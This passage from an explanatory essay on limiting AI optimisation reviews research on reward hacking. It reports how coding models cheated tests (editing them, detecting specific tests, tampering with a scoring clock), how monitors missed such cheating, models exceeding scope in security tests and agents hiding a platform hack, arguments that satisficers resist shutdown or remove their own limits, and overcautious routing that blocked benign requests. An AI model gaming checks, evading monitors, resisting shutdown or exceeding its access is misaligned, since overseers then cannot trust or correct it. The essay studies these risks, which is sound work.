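The probable reason is that the models did not learn to exploit the tests. The untrained models already made the same errors, and the errors did not become more common during training, even when Zhang trained the models for twice as long. This is the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation is partly wasted but does no harm, so a limit would not have protected anyone. The result covers small models, short problems and tests without obvious loopholes.

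Zhang also sampled 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests on them. This identified most of the problems on which training would later reward wrong programs. The result supports checking a proxy on a model's ordinary behaviour before optimising it, at least when training does not lead the model to new behaviour.

Training did lead to more exploitation in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A language model graded medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria, and a panel of other judges checked its grades. The grader's scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. By the end of training, the panel rejected most of the criteria that the grader counted as newly met. The share it rejected had risen from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. A stronger grader reduced the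 problem but did not eliminate it.

#### Removing the opportunity

Coding agents have more ways to cheat than models that write a short program, because they can explore the files around them. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a system for training such agents to fix faults in real software projects, and reports how often they took shortcuts before the system's developers added defences.

| Shortcut | Share of attempts | Defence |
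|---|---|---|
| Reading the project's history, which may contain the fix | 4.6–20.5% | Hide the history until grading |
| Editing the test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests and undo any edits |
| Downloading the published fix | 1.9% | Block network access |

These defences are capability limits. They are likely to work well against these three shortcuts, but each requires someone to notice the shortcut first.

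*hacktrace* (2026) tests a different remedy, which penalises a model whenever a detector flags it for cheating on a programming task. Some problems had visible tests that no honest solution could pass. After ordinary training, 3–6% of attempts on new problems were honest solutions that also passed a hidden set of tests, compared with 16–18% after training with strong penalties.

Weak penalties worked less well, because a successful cheat could still earn about 0.6 while a failed attempt earned slightly less than zero. Penalties change the proxy but don't weaken the optimisation, so a model still gains by cheating whenever the penalty is too small or the cheating goes undetected. Under the strong penalties, about two thirds of attempts failed the visible tests, which is a more accurate measure of what the models could do.

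### Whether models stop at a target

All of these limits act from outside the model. Developers could also tell a model how much is enough, which would make it a kind of satisficer or aspiration-based agent. This works only if the model adheres to the target.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested this with simple text tasks based on biology and economics. Some tasks have a homeostatic target, a level that the model should maintain as a body maintains its temperature, so too much is as bad as too little. In a summary of the work, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that in various scenarios the models ignored such targets and maximised the quantity without limit. They argue that the models had not simply lost track of the conversation, because the models' errors consistently resembled those of a runaway optimiser.

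The behaviour is a bad sign for safeguards that consist only of an instruction to stop at a target. It doesn't show that the models had a hidden goal of maximising, since they might have been continuing a pattern of increases already in the text. The tasks were also much simpler than real work.

Later tests suggest that models differ greatly in how readily they stop. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), six models rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions that shape their behaviour, for up to 20 rounds, and could stop sooner by declaring that they had finished. The two Anthropic models chose to stop in all of their runs, usually early. When the researchers asked Grok-4 for improvements, it kept going for 18 or 19 rounds, until the text became too long for the system to handle. Each model had only nine runs, and a model that stops early has not necessarily stopped at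 the best point.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) examines what makes an agent stop searching. The agents queried a source that kept returning useless results, and they often kept searching even after judging the results useless. When the researchers told them how many steps they had, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered near the deadline, whether it was 8 steps or 16. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, based its decision to stop partly on its own judgements of the results.

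The researchers also tried a stopping rule that the surrounding program enforced. Agents then stopped at the same point under both deadlines, because the rule depended on failed searches, not the time left. On several models, announcing a deadline led to as many correct answers as the enforced rule did, so a good score would not have shown why an agent stopped. Developers who want an agent to stop for a particular reason may therefore have to write that reason into the surrounding program, much as SatisfIA proposes for its decision rule.

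## What limits deployed systems have, and which are missing

AI companies already limit how hard their systems optimise, but they introduced most of these limits to keep training stable or to save money. A company that caps an agent at 50 steps to save money will probably raise the cap when computing gets cheaper, even if the cap was also preventing harm.

| Limit | What it restricts | Main reason for it |
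|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | How far training moves a model from a reference model | Keeping answers good despite a flawed reward model |
| Early stopping | How long training lasts | Avoiding overfitting and wasted computation |
| Effort setting | How long a model reasons before it answers | Cost and speed |
| Token and step budgets | How much a model can write and how many actions it can take | Cost, and ending runs that are stuck |
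| Hidden or read-only tests | What a coding agent can see or change | Preventing reward hacking |
| Routing to a weaker model | How capable a model people can use on some topics | Preventing misuse |

Hidden tests and routing are the clearest safety measures in the table, and both are capability limits. The KL penalty is the closest to soft optimisation used for its original purpose.

### Penalties for leaving the reference model

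In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI says it added a KL penalty to limit overoptimisation of the reward model. The researchers were worried about bad answers, not catastrophe, but they limited optimisation because they knew the reward model was a flawed proxy, and the argument for soft optimisation is the same.

Several developers have since weakened or dropped the penalty when training reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer and are often rewarded by a program that checks the final answer. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with a penalty strength β of only 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps. *DAPO*, a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University (2025), has no KL penalty, on the grounds that a model may have to move far from its starting point to learn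 long reasoning. Mistral also dropped the penalty for its Magistral model in 2025, because the model moved far from the reference model regardless and keeping a copy of the reference model used too much computation.

A KL penalty with β = 0.001 hardly restrains a model. Suppose an answer earns 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 otherwise. In the standard formula for the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence, training multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by e^(1/β). This factor is about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and about 10⁴³⁴ for β = 0.001. Training boosts wrong answers that the checker accepts as much as right ones.

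Most of these recipes still limit each training step. The algorithm "clips" its updates, which removes any benefit from making a piece of text more than about 1.2 times as likely in one step. *DAPO* raises this figure to 1.28 so that rare pieces of text can become common more quickly. Clipping does not limit the total effect of many steps. A hundred steps at 1.2 could make a very rare piece of text about 80 million times as likely.

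Training in stages has a similar gap. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) points out that developers train general-purpose models in several stages, each with its own objective and a restraint that keeps the model close to the previous stage's model. A model can stay close to its predecessor at every stage and still end up far from where it started.

Dropping the penalty may be reasonable if the checker is accurate, because the penalty then mostly slows learning. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. But a developer who drops it relies more on the checker.

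### Early stopping, effort settings and budgets

Developers typically end a training run when scores on held-out problems stop improving or when the computing budget runs out. Checking held-out scores catches overfitting, where a model does well only on the problems it trained on. It may not catch overoptimisation if those scores come from the same proxy used in training. Early stopping protects against a flawed proxy only if developers also check the model in some other way.

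Effort settings and budgets limit a model's search after training. Many companies let customers choose how long a model reasons before answering. The program that runs an agent can also cap the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it uses and the number of actions it takes. These limits are like a cap on how many moves ahead a chess program looks, but customers can usually raise them by paying more.

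A tight budget could encourage reward hacking. An agent might need fifty steps to fix a fault in a program, but only one to delete the test that reveals it. With a budget of twenty steps, it could pass only by deleting the test. A per-agent budget also doesn't limit how many agents a customer runs at once.

### Sending some requests to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safety limit. According to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers queries on some topics. These safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and they sometimes catch harmless requests because the company tuned them conservatively. Some cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers get the same underlying model, under the name Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

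A classifier model sorts biology requests into those to allow and those to divert. Anthropic started with a very broad classifier so that it could release Fable 5 earlier, by weeks or months, and then rewrote the rules to let more benign requests through. Even so, its support pages advised against using Fable models for professional biology research, because the safeguards still blocked many queries about subjects such as virology and drug design.

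Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models, initially without telling users when it did so. The policy appeared in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, and the software developer Simon Willison describes a "huge outcry" over it. Within days, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would make these requests visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

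Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected that the policy restricted the wrong people. He argued that to slow down self-improving AI, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have access. He identified a real gap, because a limit on customers doesn't restrict a developer's own use of its model.

Routing protects against dangerous requests but doesn't address the problem of a flawed proxy. Someone who asks Fable 5 to fix an ordinary bug still gets the full model, including any tendency to cheat that it learned in training.

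### Reward hacking in released models

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often coding models cheat. The researchers altered the tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the task descriptions. For example, a task might ask for a program that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The researchers told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty test, so any model that passed had broken its instructions.

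The researchers made two versions of 349 tasks from real software projects. In the version that changed a single expected answer, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks. In the version that added a test contradicting an existing one, GPT-5 cheated on 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. Cheating was much rarer on short programming-contest problems, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of those with a single changed answer.

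Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test, or that counted how often the test had called it and changed its answer on the second call. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that the program treated as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed.

These figures come from tasks designed to be impossible, so they do not show how often users encounter cheating. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, also found cheating on tasks that models could solve honestly. In June 2025 it reported that o3 had cheated in 30.4% of attempts at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% of attempts at a larger and more varied set of tasks. METR suggested that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring program there. In one case, o3 tampered with the clock that the scoring program used to time its work.

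Models also cheat outside ordinary programming work. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told models to beat a chess engine. Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often exploited flaws in the chess environment once they inferred that the engine was too strong to beat with legal moves.

#### What reduced the cheating

Zhong and colleagues also changed the conditions under which the models worked. Several of these changes correspond to limits that developers could place on deployed agents.

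| Change | Effect on cheating | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Fell to nearly zero | Performance fell |
| Make the tests read-only | Stopped edits to the tests but not other tricks | Performance largely recovered compared with hidden tests |
| Allow one submission instead of several | Fell from 38% to 33%, averaged over models | Pass rate fell from 83% to 80% |
| Let the agent stop and call for a person | Fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, with much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 | Performance fell slightly |
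| Give stricter instructions on contest problems | Fell from 92% to 1% for GPT-5 and from over 85% to 33% for o3 | No significant difference |

The third row gives a rough estimate of the trade-off in limiting search. Extra submissions solved 3 more of every hundred ordinary tasks and led to 5 more cheats in every hundred impossible ones. At these rates, extra submissions produce more new passes than new cheats if fewer than three in eight tasks have faulty tests. However, an undetected cheat may do much more damage than an unsolved task, and some of the new passes may themselves be cheats.

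Letting the agent stop was a better trade-off for the OpenAI models. In the normal set-up, an agent that reported a faulty test still had to use up its turns and kept receiving messages about failed tests. With the new option, it could end the run by submitting a short phrase asking for human help. This gave the agent an acceptable way to finish without passing, though an agent that only maximises its test score would not use it.

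#### Which cases developers noticed and corrected

Developers have corrected some of the behaviour they noticed. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes wrote code to fit particular tests instead of solving the general problem. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, it reported that this behaviour fell by 67% on average in Opus 4 and by 69% in Sonnet 4. Zhong and colleagues also found that Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheated less than Sonnet 3.7.

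While training a reasoning model, OpenAI had a second model read the first one's written reasoning, and found two tricks that had become widespread. The first model could end a program early so that the tests never ran, or tell the test program to skip them. OpenAI then repaired the training tasks.

Monitors miss a lot of cheating, though. When Zhong and colleagues asked Claude models to look for cheating in records of agents' work, the monitors caught 86–89% of cases on contest problems but only 42–65% on the larger software tasks. In one missed case, an agent was supposed to replace outdated settings in a database program. It instead made the outdated setting take priority because the faulty test required that, and the monitor accepted its justification of "backward compatibility".

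The researchers also read some records that the monitors had flagged on ordinary, solvable tasks, and found that most contained cheating. Published test scores may therefore count unrecognised reward hacking as success.

These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. More capable models generally cheated more in *ImpossibleBench*, but the improvement between Claude generations shows that training can counter this trend. That improvement also means an older, weaker model is not always more honest, so routing requests to a weaker model would not reliably reduce reward hacking.

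### Why developers don't use the purpose-built designs

A search found no developer that reports using a quantilizer or an aspiration-based agent in a deployed system. Companies publish little about how they choose among a model's outputs, so one may use such a design without saying so.

Lost performance is probably one reason developers don't use quantilizers. A quantilizer gives up the highest-scoring options on every task, including the many tasks where the proxy is accurate. Repairing a faulty test removes one way of cheating without reducing performance elsewhere. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a cautious selection rule brought no gain with the two best reward models. A company that trusts its reward model would therefore expect to lose performance for no obvious benefit.

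The benefit is also hard to see because it consists partly of accidents that don't happen. Suppose a company adopts a quantilizer and then wants slightly better results. It can reduce q by a tenth, which raises the cap on hidden harm by only 11%, and see nothing go wrong. After 22 such reductions, the cap is ten times as high. No single reduction looks reckless, and the company may notice the harm only after it has reduced q too far.

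Competition adds to this temptation, because customers can compare test scores much more easily than safety margins. Even a company that set q from the proxy's measured accuracy would have to keep to that value while its competitors optimised harder.

#### The missing base distribution

The most serious technical obstacle is that, after long reinforcement learning, a developer no longer has a base distribution that is both trusted and useful. One candidate is the model before this training, which mostly imitates human text. If it takes an acceptable step 90% of the time, it will complete a task that needs 200 acceptable steps in a row about once in 1.4 billion attempts. A quantilizer would need a q below one in a billion to select mainly successes, and Taylor's guarantee would then allow ordinary hidden harm to grow more than a billionfold.

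The other candidate is the model after training, which succeeds often enough to be useful. But reinforcement learning has already shaped its ordinary behaviour, including any cheating that earned reward. Suppose, as in the GPT-5 result, that a model cheats in 54% of its attempts at an impossible task, and that it fails the tests in the rest. Every passing attempt is then a cheat, so a quantilizer that ranks attempts by the tests and uses q = 0.5 will choose a cheat every time. This stays within the quantilizer's cap of twice the model's original cheating rate, which would be 108%, so the cap provides no protection.

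Best-of-n also makes the same model worse. If the attempts were independent, at least one would pass by cheating 79% of the time with two attempts and 96% of the time with four. To benefit from either method, the developer first needs a model that rarely cheats or a proxy that doesn't reward cheating.

A developer could use an intermediate version of the model from training as the base, choosing one that was already useful and whose behaviour people had checked carefully. This would be a compromise, because the checks would have to cover long tasks in which a single harmful step can be hard to find. Aspiration-based agents do not need a base distribution, but SatisfIA's hand-written decision rule does not fit the way companies build their main products.

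### A principled limit on general-purpose AI

Maier and colleagues argue that developers should limit optimisation deliberately, without waiting for evidence that it has gone too far. They start from a common assumption that training produces a model that fully satisfies its training objective. In reality there is always a shortfall, which they divide into three parts:

shortfall = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error.

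Optimisation error arises when training ends before it finds the best weights. Estimation error comes from limited data, and approximation error comes from a network that is too small or too simple to represent the best solution. None of these errors can be negative, so the assumption holds only if all three are zero, which never happens in practice.

Estimation error is the most worrying because it changes what the model is optimised for. For example, if most training pictures of insects show them on leaves, a network may learn to treat leaves as a sign of an insect. More training on the same pictures will not correct this. The objective is also only a proxy for what developers want.

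Maier and colleagues then apply results on heavy-tailed errors by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, among others. Developers can't measure how heavy the tail is because they can't write down the true goal, so they can't calculate in advance where the harm begins. Maier and colleagues therefore call for limiting optimisation with a safety margin, either by stopping training early or by restricting the network's capacity.

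Stopping training early increases optimisation error, and using a smaller network increases approximation error, but neither changes the objective. The proposal accepts more of both errors so that the model is less able to exploit flaws in the objective.

The argument is more convincing about the danger than about the remedy. If developers have no idea where the harm begins, they can't know how large a margin to leave, and the only limit certain to be safe would be no optimisation at all. In practice, they often have some idea. The curves measured by Gao and colleagues show that researchers can find the point where further optimisation against a particular reward model starts to do harm, if they have a better judge to compare it with. This would justify a separate, measured limit for each proxy, which is more modest than a general limit on AI.

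The claim that serious failure is a plausible default also needs more evidence. The heavy-tail results hold for particular families of distributions, and the reward models Kwa and colleagues examined mostly seemed to have light tails. Maier and colleagues reply that a general-purpose system's errors can grow in many directions that the proxy does not constrain, which is a reason for concern but does not establish how heavy the tails are.

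Maier and colleagues also argue that strong optimisation could lead to an irreversible loss of human control. This assumes that capable agents with almost any goal will benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, which some philosophers dispute. A limit on training would not restrict how much search people can add afterwards, for example by letting the model reason for longer or by choosing from more outputs.

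### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft's proposal restricts how a model may achieve its goals. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft, released in September 2026 and meant to guide model development from 2027. THE Journal reported that month that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail the task rather than work around the rules. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), any violation of the code counts as a failure, and the model must never resist correction or shutdown.

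Microsoft asked for six weeks of public comment and plans to train its models on the code afterwards. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said the discussion was urgent because about 700 OpenAI agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July and at times tried to hide what they had done. The draft responds to the concern that an AI may go to dangerous lengths to complete a task.

A model could follow the rule to fail first and still search as hard as possible among the permitted plans, so the rule is not a form of soft optimisation. It does address the situation in *ImpossibleBench*, where a model can pass only by breaking the rules and the right result is an honest failure. The benchmark's results also suggest that stating such a rule is not enough. GPT-5 cheated on more than half of the tasks with contradictory tests, even though the researchers had told it to stop if it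 found a faulty test.

Training on the rule may work better than stating it in a prompt, but that depends largely on how Microsoft scores violations. Suppose a success scores 1, and an honest failure and a detected violation both score 0. On an impossible task, a model that cheats and escapes detection 35% of the time scores 0.35 on average, while an honest model scores 0. Training would then favour cheating, even though every detected violation counts as a failure.

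To remove this advantage, a detected violation has to be penalised more than an honest failure. If monitors catch a fraction d of violations, the penalty must be at least (1 − d)/d. On large software tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that monitors caught between 42% and 65% of violations, which would require a minimum penalty of about 1.4 at the lowest rate and 0.54 at the highest. Training could also teach a model to cheat in ways that the monitors miss, which would lower d and raise the penalty needed.

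## How the protection depends on the system's strength

A limit on optimisation power can be worth having even if it would fail against a superhuman system. The argument for this has four premises about systems of moderate strength:

1. A moderately strong system reaches fewer damaging loopholes than a very strong one.
2. People can usually notice its errors and undo them.
3. Its useful tasks lie within the range of trusted behaviour, so a limited version can still do them.
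4. It cannot easily remove the limit, or get round it by building something that has no limit.

If all four conditions hold, a limit prevents some harm with little loss of useful work. Each condition becomes less likely to hold as systems grow stronger, which is the main objection to relying on such limits. The conditions can also fail at different times. People might easily supervise an agent writing a report but be unable to supervise it managing a computer network.

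### A worked example

Suppose a company has an AI agent keep its accounts and scores the agent by whether the books balance. The agent can cheat by deleting any invoice that doesn't match a payment. Ordinary, trusted behaviour includes this trick once in 2²⁰ tries, or about once in a million. The agent is a quantilizer with q = 1/128, so nothing it does becomes more than 128 times as likely as before. The chance that it cheats is then at most

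128 / 2²⁰ = 1/8,192 ≈ 0.012% per use.

In 10,000 uses, the company should expect at most about 1.2 cases. A maximiser that found the trick might use it all 10,000 times.

If the company keeps backups, 1.2 cases are tolerable. If each case costs €5,000 to find and repair, and each use of the quantilizer is worth €2 more than ordinary bookkeeping, the company gains €20,000 and expects to spend at most about €6,100 on repairs.

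Now suppose the loophole is an irreversible payment that bankrupts the company. The cap still allows about a 70% chance that this happens at least once in 10,000 uses. To keep the chance below 1%, the company could use the agent only about 80 times.

The cap must also be loose enough for the agent to succeed. If ordinary behaviour completes a task once in a billion tries, an agent with q = 1/128 completes it at most once in about 8 million, so it still almost always fails. To succeed regularly, it needs a q of about one in a billion, which may make it a billion times as likely to use the loophole. The upper limit on the probability of cheating is then 954, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1.

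The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let s be the chance that ordinary behaviour completes a task and h the chance that it does serious harm. A quantilizer that succeeds regularly needs a q of about s, so its chance of doing harm is at most

h/s.

| Task | Ordinary success, s | Ordinary harm, h | Cap needed, 1/s | Upper limit on harm per use, h/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | 1 in 128 | 1 in 2²⁰ | 128 | 0.012% |
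| Very hard task | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 2²⁰ | 10⁹ | None |
| Bookkeeping, better model | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2²⁰ | 2 | 0.0002% |
| Bookkeeping, better model that often cheats | 1 in 2 | 1 in 5 | 2 | 40% |

The guarantee is useful only while harm is much rarer than success. A more capable model can improve it, as in the third row, because the model succeeds more often without much selection. But if the same training makes cheating common, as in the fourth row, the guarantee offers very little protection. The rows show worst cases, and the real chance of harm will be lower if harmful attempts don't score well.

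### How many loopholes a system reaches

The example has one loophole, but a real task may have many. If there were a thousand loopholes as rare as this one, the agent could exploit one of them in up to 12% of uses. The h in the rule therefore has to cover every kind of serious harm, including kinds nobody has thought of.

The simulations by Pan and colleagues give some evidence that weaker systems reach fewer loopholes, but Çağatan and Zhao's boat race is a counterexample.

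Loopholes are no longer rare for the strongest models, at least in some settings. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, a standard exercise in computer security. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

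If the model's own behaviour is the base distribution, h is about 21% on this task, and any cap of five or more would permit such actions every time. The test was unusual because the model was asked to hack and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases. The figure is weak evidence of how the model behaves when it keeps accounts, but it suggests that h can be very different between tasks for the same model.

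Developers would also have trouble showing that h is small. To be 95% confident that a behaviour occurs less than once in 2²⁰ tries, they would need to examine about 3 million runs and find no instances. No team of people could read that many, so developers would have to rely on an automated monitor, and their estimate of h would leave out any instances it missed.

### Noticing errors and undoing them

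Anthropic has carried out searches on this scale. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. The company found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

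The fourth incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The outcome is partly reassuring because a developer with complete records can look back and find rare errors. But the fourth incident went undetected for about seven months. That delay would be acceptable for a wrong entry in the accounts but not for a break-in, since stolen data may have spread by then. Anthropic told the affected organisations, so they can repair their systems, but this does not undo what happened.

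Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic overlooked a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks for eleven months. A quantilizer could also fail unnoticed if, for example, an update changed the base distribution and nobody measured h again.

Imperfect monitors reduce the protection further. Zhong and colleagues found that monitors caught 42–65% of cheating on large software tasks. At those rates, monitors in the bookkeeping example would miss 0.4 to 0.7 cases per 10,000 uses, out of an expected 1.2.

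The number of uses matters as much as the rate. At a hundred uses a day, the company would expect a case about every 80 days, and someone could investigate each one. At a million uses a day, it would expect about 120 cases, too many for people to investigate every one, even though the agent and its cap are unchanged. Systems that work faster and run in more copies are harder to correct, even if each copy is no cleverer.

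Whether people can undo an error depends mostly on the kind of action. Programmers can restore an earlier version of a file, but nobody can recall a published secret or a released pathogen. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. Developers could likewise cap optimisation on work that people can undo and require human approval for everything else. A moderately strong agent might stay within these limits, as long as it can't disguise an irreversible action as a harmless one.

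### Tasks within the range of trusted behaviour

By late 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. A quantilizer that started from human behaviour would have been useless for this, because people had almost never produced a solution. Premise 3 is completely false for such problems, yet they are among the safer ones on which to optimise hard. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so the proxy is almost exact, and maximising a proxy can do little harm if its errors are tiny for every option.

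Some risk remains even there. A correct proof may prove a slightly different statement from the one people had in mind, and an agent with too much access could tamper with the checker. Both problems call for careful set-up more than soft optimisation.

The difficult cases are tasks far beyond ordinary behaviour that have no reliable check, such as planning a company's next ten years. If a plan that no person would have proposed gets a high proxy score, the plan may be brilliant or the score may be wrong, and the company would find out only after following the plan. Arbital raises a similar worry about the long run. If a very good future is very unlikely given how things are now, a quantilizer would aim for something less good.

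For more routine work, a system can be much better than a person without leaving the range of trusted behaviour. It might draft a contract as well as the best of a hundred lawyers, but in a minute. Much of the economic value of AI may come from such speed and reliability, and a cap of 100 would reduce it little.

Current systems are too uneven for a single scale of strength to separate these kinds of work. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model succeeded at some that no public model METR had evaluated before could do. But it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and in a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

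A system that optimises well but chooses its measures badly is vulnerable to Goodhart's law, because it will pursue a poor proxy effectively. It may be worse than an expert at choosing a goal but better at reaching the goal it chooses, so an average of the two abilities would hide the danger.

Whether a system is too strong is best judged one task at a time. A system is moderately strong for a task if ordinary behaviour already completes the task fairly often, does serious harm far less often, and leaves people time to notice and undo mistakes. The same model could meet this standard for bookkeeping and fail it for network security.

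### Whether limited agents stay limited

Even a system that meets this standard might not keep its limit. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) considers an agent that values paper clips and has a target of an expected total of nine, so it is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. But if the agent can change itself, it can also meet its target by becoming a maximiser.

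A maximiser for some goal U always takes the option with the highest expected U, while a satisficer for U sometimes takes a lower one. Adding a maximiser therefore generally leads to at least as much expected U. So if a satisficer has a plan that meets its threshold, handing the job to a maximiser will usually meet it too, unless the handover itself lowers expected U too much.

Arbital calls the satisficer reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because it approves of its own way of deciding but also of other ways. Suppose the car-painting AI needs a 95% chance of a pink car. Doing the painting itself gives a 97% chance and building a maximiser to do it gives a 99.99% chance, so it accepts both options.

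Although building a maximiser would be an acceptable plan, the satisficer has no reason to prefer it. If it takes the first acceptable plan it finds, it will probably just paint the car. For most of the years since Armstrong wrote, building a powerful maximiser was also far beyond any AI system.

This defence weakens as agents get better at programming. Arbital points out that a system may find it as easy to add a step that picks the highest-ranking solution as one that picks a good solution at random. Picking the highest-ranking solution takes a single command in most programming languages. The system can then remove the limit through routine coding, without intending to escape it.

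A quantilizer has better protection, because its cap applies to building a maximiser as it does to any other action. But this depends on the trusted behaviour rarely including building one. That holds for painters, but AI researchers train powerful optimisers as part of their job. An agent that quantilizes over the ordinary work of a machine-learning laboratory could build a powerful optimiser every day and stay within its cap.

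AI systems now commonly work on AI development. According to a critic's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's account of disputes over the company, Claude leads 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. The agents that do most to advance AI are therefore among those that a quantilizer would be least able to keep from building a system with unlimited optimisation power.

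One remedy, suggested on Arbital, is to count the optimisation done by anything an agent builds as part of the agent's own. A satisficer that built a maximiser would then exceed its limit. This requires a measure of optimisation power that applies to arbitrary programs, and researchers have only partial measures. Even a thermostat pushes the world towards a target, so a limit based on the measure would have to permit thermostats and forbid superhuman planners.

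Developers can instead keep the limit out of the agent's reach by having a separate computer choose among the agent's outputs. If the agent has no permission to change that computer's program, it can't remove the limit by rewriting its own code. The soft optimiser is then protected only as long as the agent is not capable of breaking into that computer. The security incidents of 2026 show that some models can get into systems that were supposed to be closed to them, though not that models try to remove their own limits.

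#### Turner's objection

Alex Turner's *Satisficers Tend To Seek Power* (2021) challenges soft optimisation more directly. Whatever its goal, an agent might resist being switched off because staying on keeps more outcomes within reach. Philosophers and AI researchers usually discuss this tendency in maximisers. Turner argues that it extends to satisficers, and the same kind of argument covers quantilizers.

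For example, an agent might be able to let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it choose any one of three others. Its goal ranks the four outcomes, and there are 24 possible rankings. A maximiser keeps running in the 18 rankings that put one of those three outcomes first.

A quantilizer whose base distribution gives all four outcomes equal probability, with q = 1/2, picks at random between its top two. In 12 of the 24 rankings, both of these outcomes require it to keep running, and it never lets people switch it off. In the other 12, it lets them do so half the time, so it doesn't favour being switched off under any ranking. A satisficer that accepts either of its top two outcomes and picks between them at random behaves the same way.

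The example depends on a base distribution that treats all outcomes alike. Suppose instead that trusted operators let people shut the system down in 99% of cases. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 then resists in at most 2% of cases, whatever its goal. This cap holds despite the argument from counting outcomes, which is a good reason to start from real human behaviour. With q = 0.01, however, the cap rises to 100%, so the agent could resist every time. Turner's objection is therefore stronger the harder the agent optimises.

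Agents that aim for a target can avoid some of the pressure to prevent interruption if designers choose the target with care. Suppose people will interrupt a task 30% of the time, and the agent always succeeds when they don't. An agent that must succeed with 95% probability has to make interruption less likely, but one with a 60% target can leave people free to interrupt. Designers would have to accept a less reliable agent and know roughly how often people will want to intervene.

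An agent with limited optimisation power can still come into conflict with the people its task affects. If they strongly oppose its goal, even a modest one, it gains by stopping them from interfering. Limiting how hard it pursues the goal makes extreme measures less likely, but designers also need the agent to refuse some tasks, or people to approve its plans.

### What METR's assessments imply

METR assessed the strength of Anthropic's models several times in 2026, and these assessments bear on how long "moderately strong" remains a fair description. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that a model as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found the evidence Anthropic gave inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, because later evidence indicated that the model could not do research and development in key domains.

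By June, METR could no longer put an upper bound on the newest model's capabilities with its existing tests. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of models pursuing aims of their own in high-stakes settings was low as of July. They were confident mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. The review was fairly lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

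This judgement supports the view that current systems are weak enough for imperfect safeguards to help. Taylor and colleagues rejected this kind of safety as a long-term answer because it depends on the system being unable to do something. Anthropic's own case also starts from what its models can't do: the first claim in its *Risk Report* is that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they would struggle to do harm unnoticed.

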